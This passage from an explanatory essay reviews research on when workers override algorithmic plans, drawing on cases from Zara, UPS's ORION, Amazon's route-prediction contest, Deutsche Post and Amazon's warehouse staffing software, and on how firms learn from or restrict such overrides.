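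Some algebra shows what goes wrong. Let *a* be the software's estimate, *p* the adjustment that the worker's private information justifies, and *e* the worker's own mistake. If the software is right apart from the missing fact, the correct answer is *a* + *p*. With a weight of *w* on the software's estimate,

worker's estimate = *a* + *p* + *e*

blended estimate = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × (*a* + *p* + *e*) = *a* + (1 − *w*) × (*p* + *e*)

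error of the blend = (1 − *w*) × *e* − *w* × *p*

The blend omits a share *w* of what the worker knows and includes a share 1 − *w* of the worker's mistake. On day one, *p* is 20 and *e* is zero, so equal weighting gives an estimate that is 10 minutes too low. On day two, *p* is zero and *e* is 20, so the estimate is 10 minutes too high.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice weighting. In their online experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to blend their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they had valuable private information, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20%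 to 61%.

In a second experiment, people saw which inputs the algorithm used but not how it combined them, and their prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%. A route planner could similarly disclose its inputs by showing drivers that an estimate includes current traffic but not today's roadworks.

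Another remedy is to ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* and prove in a simplified model that it gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. In the road example, a worker asked only for an adjustment has to estimate the effect of the closure but not ordinary traffic, so misjudging ordinary traffic can't affect the forecast. On day two, the worker has nothing to enter.

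Both remedies require people to identify what they know. An experienced driver may sense that a street will be slow without being able to say why, and a rule that accepts only facts people can name would discard that knowledge along with the bad guesses.

Blends with near-equal weights are realistic. In an experiment with 69 people, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that participants' final forecasts gave an average weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from a human expert. Because these are averages over many forecasts, they don't show that each person kept to one weight.

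People can also count the same fact twice. Suppose the software has already raised its estimate from 30 to 50 minutes because of the closure. A driver who hears about the closure on the radio and adds another 20 minutes will expect 70. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this error, called correlation neglect, in a model of when AI help improves decisions. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, made this error by ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

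### Taking the easy cases first

Radiologists also provide the best evidence on what happens when people rearrange their work to make it easier. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million diagnoses. Each doctor had a queue of scans to read in order of arrival but could change the order. Doctors tended to group similar scans and prioritise those they expected to finish quickly, much as couriers favour the nearest stop.

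The scans reached the doctors' queues at random, so some queues were more tempting to reorder than others by chance. Ibanez and colleagues used this variation to separate the effect of reordering from differences between doctors and cases, and found that reordering made doctors slower. According to Health Imaging's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, departures from the queue increased reading times by 13%, and without them the practice would have saved 2,494 hours a year and made 3% more profit.

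Ibanez and colleagues found that doctors worked faster when the queue happened to put similar scans together, but that grouping the scans themselves slowed them down. Repetition still saved them time, but they lost more by departing from the queue, probably because they had to look through the list and choose.

Estimates in the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues imply that a doctor with no previous cases took roughly 8% longer to read a scan out of order than in order. The increase was about 5% if the scan repeated the previous type and about 14% if the doctor had picked the quickest one available. These comparisons adjust for scan type and number of images, so they don't simply reflect some scans being harder than others.

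Doctors can benefit from reordering their cases even though it adds reading time. A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging's *99 Problems* describes doing the quickest cases first because a shorter stack felt better and fewer colleagues came to ask about the rest. The packers who rejected tight boxes also made their work easier, but the effort they avoided may have been wasting Alibaba's time as well.

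### Pursuing a different goal

An override can benefit the worker but harm the firm. Some remote radiologists choose scans from a shared list, and their pay varies with the scan. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a study in which low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved had significantly shorter turnaround times. Reading takes up little of the turnaround time, so the researchers concluded that radiologists were picking up these scans sooner. The radiologist earns more, but a patient whose scan is urgent and pays poorly may wait longer.

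Ride-hailing drivers can face a similar conflict. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Asian platform that recommends where drivers should go to find passengers. The recommendations are meant to make the whole system efficient. Suppose a driver can expect a fare within five minutes in the city centre and within 12 minutes in a suburb with no drivers. Sending one driver to the suburb may serve more passengers overall, but that driver loses seven minutes. Refusing is sensible for the driver, and a better demand forecast wouldn't change that.

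Conflicting goals only partly explain why drivers overrode recommendations. Drivers were also less likely to follow a recommendation when it contradicted their own experience of the same place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else.

A driver's experience of a place may provide valuable information that the platform lacks, but it may also be a small sample. Suppose a location produces a quick fare 70% of the time. Of 1,000 drivers who have tried it twice, about 90 will have failed both times and may remember it as a bad spot. The platform has records of all 2,000 attempts, so their memories add nothing to the data available to its software. But a driver who has noticed that the taxi rank is behind a locked barrier can add information missing from those records.

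Copying other drivers has similar limits. They may have seen a concert ending, but they may also be copying one another, so ten cars on a corner could reflect one person's guess. If the software is meant to spread drivers out, a driver who sees many colleagues in one place has a reason to go elsewhere.

### Old habits at Zara

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara pursued a different goal from the one their pricing software was built for, without gaining from it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the managers who set Zara's clearance prices in each country. The software recommended the prices it predicted would bring in the most revenue, and a pilot in two countries in 2008 had increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Yet in the winter sale of 2010, managers followed only 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4%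 in countries where franchises ran them.

When managers overrode the recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

After Zara introduced the software, managers kept cutting prices in the same situations as before, when stock looked likely to outlast the sale or when they wanted to merge two price categories and have fewer prices to set. In the countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week that stock seemed likely to last raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and each extra price category raised it by 2.6 points.

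Selling everything can reduce revenue. A shop with 100 shirts takes in €1,400 if it sells 70 at €20, but only €1,200 if it sells them all at €12. Zara's managers earned more when revenue was higher, so clearing the shelves at any price was against their own interest as well as the firm's. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the cuts to habit and to the software's screen, which copied the old reports and displayed stock and sales prominently. They acknowledge that field data cannot prove which bias was responsible. They also did not test each price cut against the recommended price, so the evidence that the overrides lost money comes largely from the earlier pilot.

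Zara tried to draw managers' attention to revenue. In 2011 it began to show them clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's value at full price, which had no significant effect on adherence. In 2012 it added the same manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence at the franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the countries with Zara's own stores. Showing managers the revenue figure seems to have worked better when they could compare it with the previous year's.

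That estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so anything else that affected only the franchises in 2012 would distort it. The franchise managers who had followed the software least improved by 15 points, while those who had followed it most fell by almost five. Some of that pattern would probably have appeared anyway, since people with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

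Having more prices to set had the opposite effect at the franchises, where each extra category made a departure slightly less likely. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, summarizes a consistent finding by Snyder and co-authors that people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly. So under pressure, some people follow the software and others fall back on an old rule. Whether a busy manager overrides or accepts a recommendation is weak evidence of whether there is a problem with it.

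### Losing trust after a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, on how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, people and a statistical model used the same application data to forecast how well students had done in an MBA programme. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's accuracy, their own, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

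People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

The participants had the same data as the model, so they had no private information to justify abandoning it. Drivers can know things the planner doesn't. If a planner sends a van to a closed bridge, its map is out of date, and the driver has good reason to doubt its next instruction to cross that river. Distrust becomes harmful when the driver extends it to places where the map is accurate. Participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, whereas a driver can reject a single stop and follow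 the rest of the route. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, instead found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This is compatible with the earlier result if people trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when it errs. But Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

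Overconfidence can also look like distrust. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and less because they underestimated the AI. Telling workers how accurate the software is would therefore address only the smaller cause.

Field workers can seldom make a fair comparison between their own judgment and the algorithm's. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes a preference for people over algorithms that generally do better from a "softer" preference held without clear evidence about which does better. A driver who has never seen how long the planned route actually takes can show only the softer kind, and may turn out to be right.

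### Does experience make overrides better?

Experience made the radiologists more likely to reorder their queues but only slightly reduced the harm to their performance. Estimates in the appendix to Ibanez and colleagues' paper imply that a doctor would have to read more than 200,000 scans before the basic 8% penalty disappeared. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more expertise relied less on algorithmic forecasts and performed worse as a result.

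At Zara, by contrast, managers who had used the software in more sales campaigns followed it more often. The simplest model estimates an increase of 1.3 percentage points per campaign, while models with more controls estimate 27 to 42 points. An increase is plausible, but not one of 27 to 42 points, which would take a manager from never following the software to always following it within four campaigns. The models with more controls also adjust for the campaign and the country. Because most managers gained one campaign's experience each season, those adjustments leave little variation from which to estimate the effect.

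Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-augmented work and domain experience*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They argue that people with intermediate experience in their field work best with an algorithm. Experience makes people better at recognizing inaccurate predictions but also more averse to taking advice, so veterans may reject good advice along with the bad.

The studies also measure different kinds of experience. Zara's managers were getting used to a tool, the radiologists were accumulating cases, and the Instacart shoppers who gained most from route advice knew a particular store. Knowing a place gives a worker facts that the software may lack, but spending years in a job doesn't necessarily do so. The better and worse bail judges had served for similar lengths of time.

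Practice improves judgment mainly when people find out how their decisions turned out, and overriding provides poor feedback. A driver who reaches a locked gate learns about it at once, but one who reverses the order of stops every morning for ten years never sees how long the planned order would have taken. That driver can become very confident in a route that takes ten minutes longer each day than the planned one.

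## How do firms use overrides to improve their plans?

Firms can use overrides as evidence that something is missing from the plan. Some look for the cause and correct it. Others have software learn what people usually do and plan for that, as Alibaba did when it prescribed larger boxes. Learning from behaviour takes less work, but it copies people's habits along with their knowledge. For example, the software could learn a slow route from a driver who has taken it every morning for ten years.

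### Why drivers could not use UPS's first routes

Before UPS had its routing software, ORION, its engineers arranged the streets of each area into a "base route", a standard order that stayed in use for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it and used their judgment to adjust it, since not every street had a delivery every day. The first version of ORION ignored the base route and looked for the cheapest sequence that met every delivery window.

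Laboratory tests suggested that UPS's new routes would save money. The project team then drove the routes in a car, simulating each delivery. After several months of tests and improvements, the team concluded that drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the project 12 months to prove the idea or shut down.

Holland and colleagues describe what had gone wrong. The routes changed too much from day to day. Regular patterns helped drivers work efficiently, for example by keeping them away from a school when classes ended. The software did not account for how loaders had arranged the van, so drivers took longer to find each parcel. It scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, but businesses expected them early. The map also put some customers in the wrong place and gave very inaccurate travel times. Comparing computed costs could not have revealed these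 faults, because those costs did not include them.

UPS had few written rules for what made a good route, so the team spent months building routes by hand for one van in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, using several days of real deliveries. The operations researchers had treated the task as a travelling salesman problem, while the industrial engineers judged the results by the company's existing methods. The two groups eventually agreed to build the base route into the software.

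UPS compared past deliveries with the base route to work out how early or late each customer's turn could come. A customer might be third on one day and tenth on another because the number of earlier stops varied. The software could then place that customer anywhere from third to tenth without a penalty. If each position outside the range cost 50 cents, moving the customer to 14th place would cost $2, so the software would do it only if that saved more than $2 elsewhere. Planners could adjust the limits, for instance to keep routes close to the base route at Christmas, when vans are full. UPS added penalties for left turns and zigzagging in the same round of changes.

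UPS bought a commercial map and corrected it with its own GPS data, because commercial maps were not precise enough. Handheld computers recorded where drivers delivered each parcel, and devices in the vans recorded the path each driver took and where they parked. If drivers keep handing over parcels 200 metres from where the map puts an address, the map is probably wrong. This is a safer way to learn from drivers than copying their order of stops, because where a customer accepts a parcel depends much less on the driver's habits.

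The corrections took a lot of work. UPS first estimated that preparing one route for ORION would take 17 person-days, much of it spent on the map. Better tools reduced this to six person-days, or about 330,000 for 55,000 drivers.

### How ORION compared with UPS's drivers

In 2008 UPS tried ORION on every route at a small centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Testing the whole centre meant that a gain on one route could not hide a loss on another. Overall results did not improve until the team had corrected the company's data and the map, and trained the drivers and managers.

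Holland and colleagues report that the ORION software's adjustments to the base route were, on average, better than the drivers' own. The software saved money mainly by sending drivers back to fewer neighbourhoods and by making small changes to the base route. In one example, its route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's, partly because it visited two areas once each instead of twice.

This fits the evidence that couriers favour nearby stops over a good overall sequence. But by then ORION had the position limits, the turn penalties and the corrected map, which included much of what had made drivers better than the first version. The result therefore doesn't show that an optimizer without those additions would beat drivers and, since it is an average, it doesn't show that drivers should never override.

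UPS put the cost of developing and deploying ORION at $295 million, and its savings up to December 2015 at $320 million. UPS expected ORION to save 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year at full deployment. That is about seven miles and $22 to $29 per driver per day, for 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year.

A finance unit with no stake in the project verified the estimates, which makes them more credible than most company figures. But they don't isolate the effect of the new sequences, because each centre had to update its work measurements and check its base routes before it could start using ORION. Some of those corrections might also have helped drivers who chose their own sequences.

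UPS also worked hard to persuade drivers and managers. Every driver took two simulated ORION rides in their own van, and the deployment team showed drivers how the routes performed before requiring drivers to follow them. For managers, UPS built a game in which the player chose the next customer and the computer optimized the rest of the route and reported the total cost. Players could undo a choice and try another. Drivers on the road never get this kind of feedback, although the game's costs were only as accurate as the model that calculated them.

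To measure the results, UPS monitored each centre before, during and after deployment. The deployment team could move on only when the centre had held a set level of improvement for at least two weeks. This stopped teams from leaving too early, but it can also exaggerate the gain. Performance varies from week to week, so a team that stays long enough is likely to see two good weeks eventually.

The further gains in the second year are stronger evidence that the improvement lasted. They came partly from planners using ORION's routes to revise the base route and to judge more accurately how much work to put in each van. Holland and colleagues don't report how often drivers followed ORION's routes, so we can't tell whether the centres where drivers followed them most saved the most.

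UPS also let people in the field question a route. With one key, they could send all the relevant data to the operations research group, along with a question or concern. The group analysed the route, replied, and used these reports to improve the algorithm and find errors in the data. Such a report is more useful than a logged deviation because the person can say what seems to be wrong.

More recently, UPS has been building a "digital twin", a computer model of its whole network that updates every ten minutes. Constantin (2026), in *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network*, also reports that the company is using radio tags to track parcels across all its US vehicles. With better tracking, UPS can learn sooner that a parcel is in the wrong place, but it still needs another source to learn why a driver changed the order of stops.

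### Amazon's contest to imitate drivers

UPS used past deliveries to limit how far its optimizer could move a stop. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went further and held a contest for programs that could predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit a set of stops. The contest attracted 2,285 participants and offered $175,000 in prizes.

Amazon's drivers already received computed routes, but often changed them. The contest announcement, which Cook and colleagues quote, says drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops go together. Amazon hoped to build that knowledge into its plans.

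Contestants trained their programs on the 6,112 released routes, then predicted 3,072 hidden ones. Of the released routes, 2,718 were labeled high quality, 3,292 medium and 102 low. It is unclear who assigned the labels. Cook and colleagues write that Amazon did, for reasons it did not disclose, whereas Shao and Cheng (2023), in *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics*, write that the drivers did. If the drivers did, a "high" label might mean that a route was pleasant to drive rather than that it served Amazon well.

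The score combined two measures of how far a prediction was from the driver's route:

score = sequence deviation × average travel time per edit

Sequence deviation measures how scrambled the predicted order of stops is compared with the driver's. Suppose the driver visited A, B, C and D, and a program predicts A, C, B, D. In the driver's order, the predicted stops have positions 1, 3, 2 and 4. Counting the depot as position 0, the jumps between them are 1, 2, 1 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each jump and adding the results gives 2. The largest possible total for four stops is 6, so the deviation is 2/6, or one third.

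An edit is an insertion, deletion or substitution needed to turn the predicted sequence into the driver's. A perfect match scores zero, and because edits are weighted by travel time, confusing two neighbouring houses raises the score much less than confusing two stops at opposite ends of town.

Cook and colleagues won the $100,000 first prize with a score of 0.0248, ahead of the next two teams at 0.0353 and 0.0391. Their program still searched for a short route, but the route had to follow patterns they had found in the training data. For a later version of the program, the table shows how much each step improved the match on 1,107 high-quality routes.

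| How the program orders the stops | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| Shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| Shortest time, finishing each zone before starting another | 0.049 |
| Also using the zone order of one similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also using patterns in Amazon's zone codes and further past-route constraints | 0.020 |
| Using the driver's actual zone order, unknown for a new route | 0.005 |

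A zone is a small area that Amazon labels with a code, such as A-2.1D, and an average route had about 20 zones. To order the zones on a new route, the program looked for a past route from the same depot that shared as many of those zones as possible, preferring high-quality routes. If the driver on that past route had gone from zone A to B to C, and the new route contained only A and C, the program added the constraint that A must come before C.

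The zone codes also helped. Drivers tended to finish all the zones with the same final letter before moving to the next letter, going up through the numbers in one group and down in the next. For example, they might visit 2.1D, 2.2D and 2.3D, then 2.3C, 2.2C and 2.1C.

A program given the driver's zone order could match the driver's route almost perfectly, even if it ordered the stops within each zone by travel time alone. Success in the contest therefore depended mostly on predicting the order of zones. Cook and colleagues think large-scale features such as zone order probably came from Amazon's algorithms, with drivers making local adjustments. If so, a program could have won largely by reconstructing Amazon's existing planner, without learning much about parking or difficult roads. Checking this would require the routes Amazon originally planned, which have not been released.

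Past routes were also more useful for some parts of the day than for others. In *Learn Global and Optimize Local*, Ghosh, Kuiper and colleagues (2021) varied how much weight their model gave to past routes versus distance. Past routes mattered most for choosing the first zone. Near the end of the route, the model did better without them, using the time needed to return to the depot instead.

### Inferring what drivers are trying to achieve

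Cook and colleagues found their regularities by studying the data. Inverse optimization automates part of this work. It takes the routes people chose and finds an objective function that would make those routes the best, whereas an ordinary optimizer is given the objective function and finds the best route.

Suppose a driver can take a route of 14 minutes with three left turns, or one of 18 minutes with a single left turn, and chooses the longer one. Assume that the driver minimizes

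cost = minutes + *w* × left turns

where *w* is the number of minutes the driver would spend to avoid one left turn. The longer route is the better choice if

18 + *w* ≤ 14 + 3*w*, or *w* ≥ 2

The next day, the driver takes a 20-minute route with one left turn instead of a 25-minute route with none. This implies that 20 + *w* ≤ 25, so *w* is at most 5. Together, the two choices suggest that the driver treats a left turn as equivalent to two to five extra minutes of driving. A planner can use a value in that range for streets the driver has never visited.

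Real choices rarely fit one formula exactly, so researchers usually look for the weights that leave the smallest total loss:

loss = cost of the driven route − cost of the best available route

Both costs use the same trial weights. If every weight could be zero, all routes would have zero cost, and the loss would be zero even though the weights explained nothing. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by requiring other routes to cost more the more they differ from the driven one. On Amazon's data, the method learned the cost of moving from one zone to another and, with some added rules about zones, scored 0.0302, which would have placed it second among the 48 finalists.

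*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* describes a newer method that learns both costs and rules. It starts with a list of possible rules, such as "finish this group of zones before starting the next", and estimates how strongly drivers seem to prefer each one. On Amazon's routes, where a lower score is better, the method scored 0.063 with distances alone, 0.057 with learned zone costs and 0.053 with both costs and rules. That is still much worse than the winning score from 2021, but a manager can read the rules and ask whether there is a reason for them.

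The same paper shows how a missing rule can distort the weights. In its simulation, a production planner allowed each factory to make no more than five products. When the list included that rule, the method gave total return nearly 50 times as much weight as either of the other two goals. Without the rule, it gave all three goals equal weight, because it had to account for the planner's choices in some other way. Similarly, a routing program without data on locked gates could treat detours around them as evidence of a preference for certain streets.

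Inverse optimization also assumes that people choose well by their own standards. In the left-turn example, the driver may have taken the longer route only because a colleague taught it to him. The method would still set the value of avoiding a left turn at two minutes or more, and the planner could then apply that figure across the whole city.

### Are drivers' routes worth copying?

One route from Amazon's data shows the trade-off between speed and likeness, though the numbers are easy to misread. Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, compare three ways of ordering the same stops:

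| Travel time | What the figure denotes |
|---|---|
| 172 minutes | The fastest route their solver found that finishes each zone before starting another |
| 177 minutes | The route in Amazon's data, which the text describes as driven and the caption as planned by Amazon |
| 174.5 minutes | A computed route that is more like Amazon's than the fastest one is |

The 172 minutes are not the shortest possible time, because the solver had to follow one pattern from the real routes. The 177 minutes could reflect the driver's choice, Amazon's planning or both. The 174.5-minute route balances only travel time and similarity to the real routes. Nobody drove it to find out whether it was easier or safer than the 172-minute route.

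The five-minute gap in this example is also unusually small. On the 1,107 routes that Cook and colleagues analysed, the shortest tours averaged 181 minutes, the shortest tours that kept zones together averaged 187, and the tours drivers took averaged 204. The average gap between the last two was therefore 17 minutes. Keeping zones together requires only about a quarter of the extra time drivers took over the shortest tours. The rest may have gone towards better parking and safer streets, or it may simply have been lost.

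Mesa and colleagues' method can produce several routes for the same stops, without assuming that the driver's route is best. Each route is either faster than the others or more like past routes. For about 80% of the test routes, the method found at least two. A manager can then see that a route more like past ones would take, say, two and a half minutes longer. To decide whether to accept the extra time, the manager still needs to know what advantages the past routes have.

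Adding measures of how neat a route looks on a map, such as how compact it is or how often it crosses itself, made predictions of drivers' actual routes worse than using travel time and zones alone. Planners who judge a route by its appearance may therefore predict drivers' choices poorly.

Delivery windows provide the clearest evidence against copying everything drivers do. Cook and colleagues calculated that the drivers' tours missed 647 windows across about 163,000 stops, nearly as many as computed tours that ignored windows altogether. Their program could meet every window on routes that kept zones together. But adding the windows to their best set of constraints worsened the score from about 0.020 to 0.021, because the contest rewarded similarity to the drivers' tours even where the drivers had been late.

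The drivers may have had good reasons for being late, or the estimated travel times may have been wrong. A likeness score cannot distinguish these cases from a mistake because it measures how well a program predicts the route. A program that perfectly predicts a bad route still gets the best possible score, zero.

Copying also spreads individual quirks. The winning program took the order of zones from a single past route, so one driver's detour on one day could constrain another driver's plan. Combining several past routes did not improve the program's score.

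### Planning the route that a courier will take

Firms benefit from predicting the route a courier will actually take, even when it is not the fastest one, because they can then tell customers when to expect their parcels. Suppose the fastest order would bring the courier to an address at 10:00, but the courier will follow their usual order and arrive at 11:30. If the firm tells the customer 10:00, its estimate will be wrong by an hour and a half.

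In *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, Arikan and Witt explain that experienced couriers at the German postal company know where to park, when to visit certain businesses and which neighbours will take a parcel at what time of day. The company considered it almost impossible to collect all this knowledge and keep it up to date, so it decided to learn from past tours instead.

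*Human-Centric Parcel Delivery at Deutsche Post with Operations Research and Machine Learning* (Arıkan, Kranz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that derives precedence constraints from a courier's past deliveries and then optimizes the route within them. If a courier has nearly always visited the bakery before the school, the route can keep that order while rearranging the stops around them. Deutsche Post uses the system to plan daily routes for about 13,000 delivery districts and to provide live tracking and estimated delivery times for 1.6 million parcels a day.

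According to Arıkan and colleagues, these individual routes make accurate delivery-time predictions possible, which helps customers arrange to be at home. But accurate predictions aren't evidence that couriers finish sooner.

*Challenges Solutions in Deploying OR Projects* (Sal, 2020), an earlier presentation by a member of the same team, reports that pilots significantly increased "tour loyalty", the extent to which couriers follow the planned tour. Loyalty is likely to rise whenever a firm plans what its couriers already do. Suppose a courier drives a 60-minute route every day when the planned route would take 50. If the firm adopts the courier's route as its plan, loyalty rises to 100%, but the drive still takes 60 minutes.

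This also makes the habit harder to find later. Once the plan prescribes the courier's usual order, there is no deviation to investigate. Each new day of data seems to confirm that the order is right, including data from new couriers who follow the plan.

### Finding the reason for a change

Firms can reduce this problem by asking people why they change a plan. Sal describes how dispatchers at DHL check the tours proposed by freight software and give constant feedback to the data scientists. The software went from idea to production in three months, and Sal credits the close contact with dispatchers for how quickly it adapted to the business's needs.

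The group took a similar approach with its letter carriers. The first plans had problems with missing addresses, street restrictions and carriers' preferences for one side of the road, so the company let users correct the data and change the delivery sequence by hand. It is useful to record these two kinds of change separately, because a corrected address helps everyone who delivers there, while a new sequence may suit only one person.

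Software may be able to catch some errors before a driver has to. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could spot impractical delivery routes in India. The models identified problems such as routes through parks or bodies of water with high accuracy. The study did not use these assessments to improve the routes, leaving that for future research. Such a model could flag a route across a lake without records of drivers avoiding it, but it is unlikely to have data on whether a particular shop closes for lunch.

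When nobody can explain a pattern in a courier's route, it may help to see whether a substitute repeats it. If the regular courier always visits the bakery first because it accepts parcels only before ten, a substitute will probably start doing the same after a failed delivery or two. If the courier just likes to have coffee there, the pattern should disappear while the substitute is working. This test fails if the substitute learned the order from the regular courier or from a plan that already includes it.

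A firm can also test a learned constraint by dropping it on randomly chosen days. The comparison has to include failed deliveries and return trips as well as driving time, because local knowledge may be preventing those failures and extra trips. Suppose planning without the bakery constraint saves four minutes of driving a day but causes a 15-minute return trip one day in three. The constraint then saves an average of one minute a day and is worth keeping. If the return trip is needed only one day in ten, dropping the constraint saves an average of two and a half minutes a day, even if the courier has followed it for years.

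## How do firms restrict overrides, and what limits them?

Firms restrict overrides by blocking them in software or by discouraging them, for example by requiring a written reason, scoring workers on adherence or disciplining them. These measures can make workers follow the plan more often, but can also lead them to bypass the system and falsify records, which leaves the firm with worse data for its next plan. The law sets few limits on enforcement. European rules mostly give supervisors the authority to override, and American warehouse laws restrict quotas rather than plans.

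### Amazon's staffing software

In June and July 2026, Business Insider drew on internal documents and messages to report on Amazon's attempt to automate warehouse staffing. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks summarised the June article in *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). According to that summary, the main tool recalculates about every three minutes how many people each part of a warehouse needs, then recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's planners hoped to bring it to every robotics-enabled fulfilment centre in North America within the year.

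The planners projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 for each hour saved, so the figure appears to include labour costs but not others, such as the cost of parcels that leave late. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

Many managers ignored the software's recommendations, found ways around them, or asked engineers to switch the controls off, according to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻*, a detailed account of the July article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes. The manager who asked could stop enforcement in practice, but only because the product manager agreed.

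The managers said the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. It recommended staff cuts when package volume dipped briefly, and it took people away from urgent work. One manager asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavy colleague was much better at a certain job than a small woman of 67. Other complaints were about faults. Workers could not take on new tasks while two systems synchronized, and one manager blamed the automatic moves for packages that kept circulating through the building.

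Some managers also overrode the plan to keep enough staff to protect their own area's output. Suppose moving one worker lowers output in a manager's area by 20 packages an hour and raises it in another area by 50. The building gains 30 packages an hour, but the manager who gives up the worker looks less productive. Enforcing the plan would solve this problem, but so would judging managers by the whole building's output, which would still let them act on what they see.

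Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," one document read, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). Amazon planned to limit how far managers could depart from a recommendation. One measure of success was fewer manual staffing changes, which enforcement would achieve even if the warehouses ran worse.

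Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. A spokesperson said the company was testing the software at a small number of US warehouses, where managers still made the final staffing decisions but had better information. According to Amazon, some of the quotations came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot and did not describe the current system. Amazon also said that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that only a handful of managers were in the chat channel, which existed to collect constructive criticism. It considered broad conclusions premature and said it would keep improving the software in response to tests and employees' feedback before any wider rollout. The company said the tools should make staffing decisions more consistent without replacing managers' judgment.

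The documents and the reply don't necessarily conflict. Managers can have the final say during a pilot even if planners intend to restrict them later, and an early plan may never be adopted. In August, BGR still described the stricter controls as something Amazon planned to introduce.

### Does measuring a plan require enforcing it?

According to IT之家, one of the documents contained the argument that enforcement is needed to properly measure how accurate the algorithm is. This is partly right, because Amazon does not see how a rejected recommendation would have worked, and managers may accept recommendations mainly on easy shifts.

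But Amazon can check a forecast of package volume against actual arrivals whether or not managers move their staff as recommended. It needs managers to follow the recommendations only to measure the effect of moving people, and even then not everywhere or all the time.

Amazon could enforce the plan on randomly chosen days at some sites and let managers override it on the other days, much as Zalando blocked price changes at random. If Amazon enforced the plan at every site every day, it would have no current results with managers' changes to compare against. Comparing results from before and after enforcement began would not solve this, since package volumes change with the season.

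A standard formula gives a rough idea of how long such a trial would take:

days needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

The two constants give a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose the number of packages handled per labour hour varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, and Amazon wants to detect a 2% difference. It needs 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392 warehouse-days in each group, or 784 in total. Ten warehouses would provide these in about 11 weeks. The trial should probably run longer, because a backlog from one day affects the next, but a small number of sites would be enough.

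Managers would probably ask to suspend enforcement on the worst days, as they did in the pilot. Amazon should still count those days in the enforcement group, because dropping them would leave that group with the easier days and make the software look better than it is. The trial should also count late parcels and injuries, since a warehouse can save labour hours by letting either increase.

### Reasons, scores and bonuses

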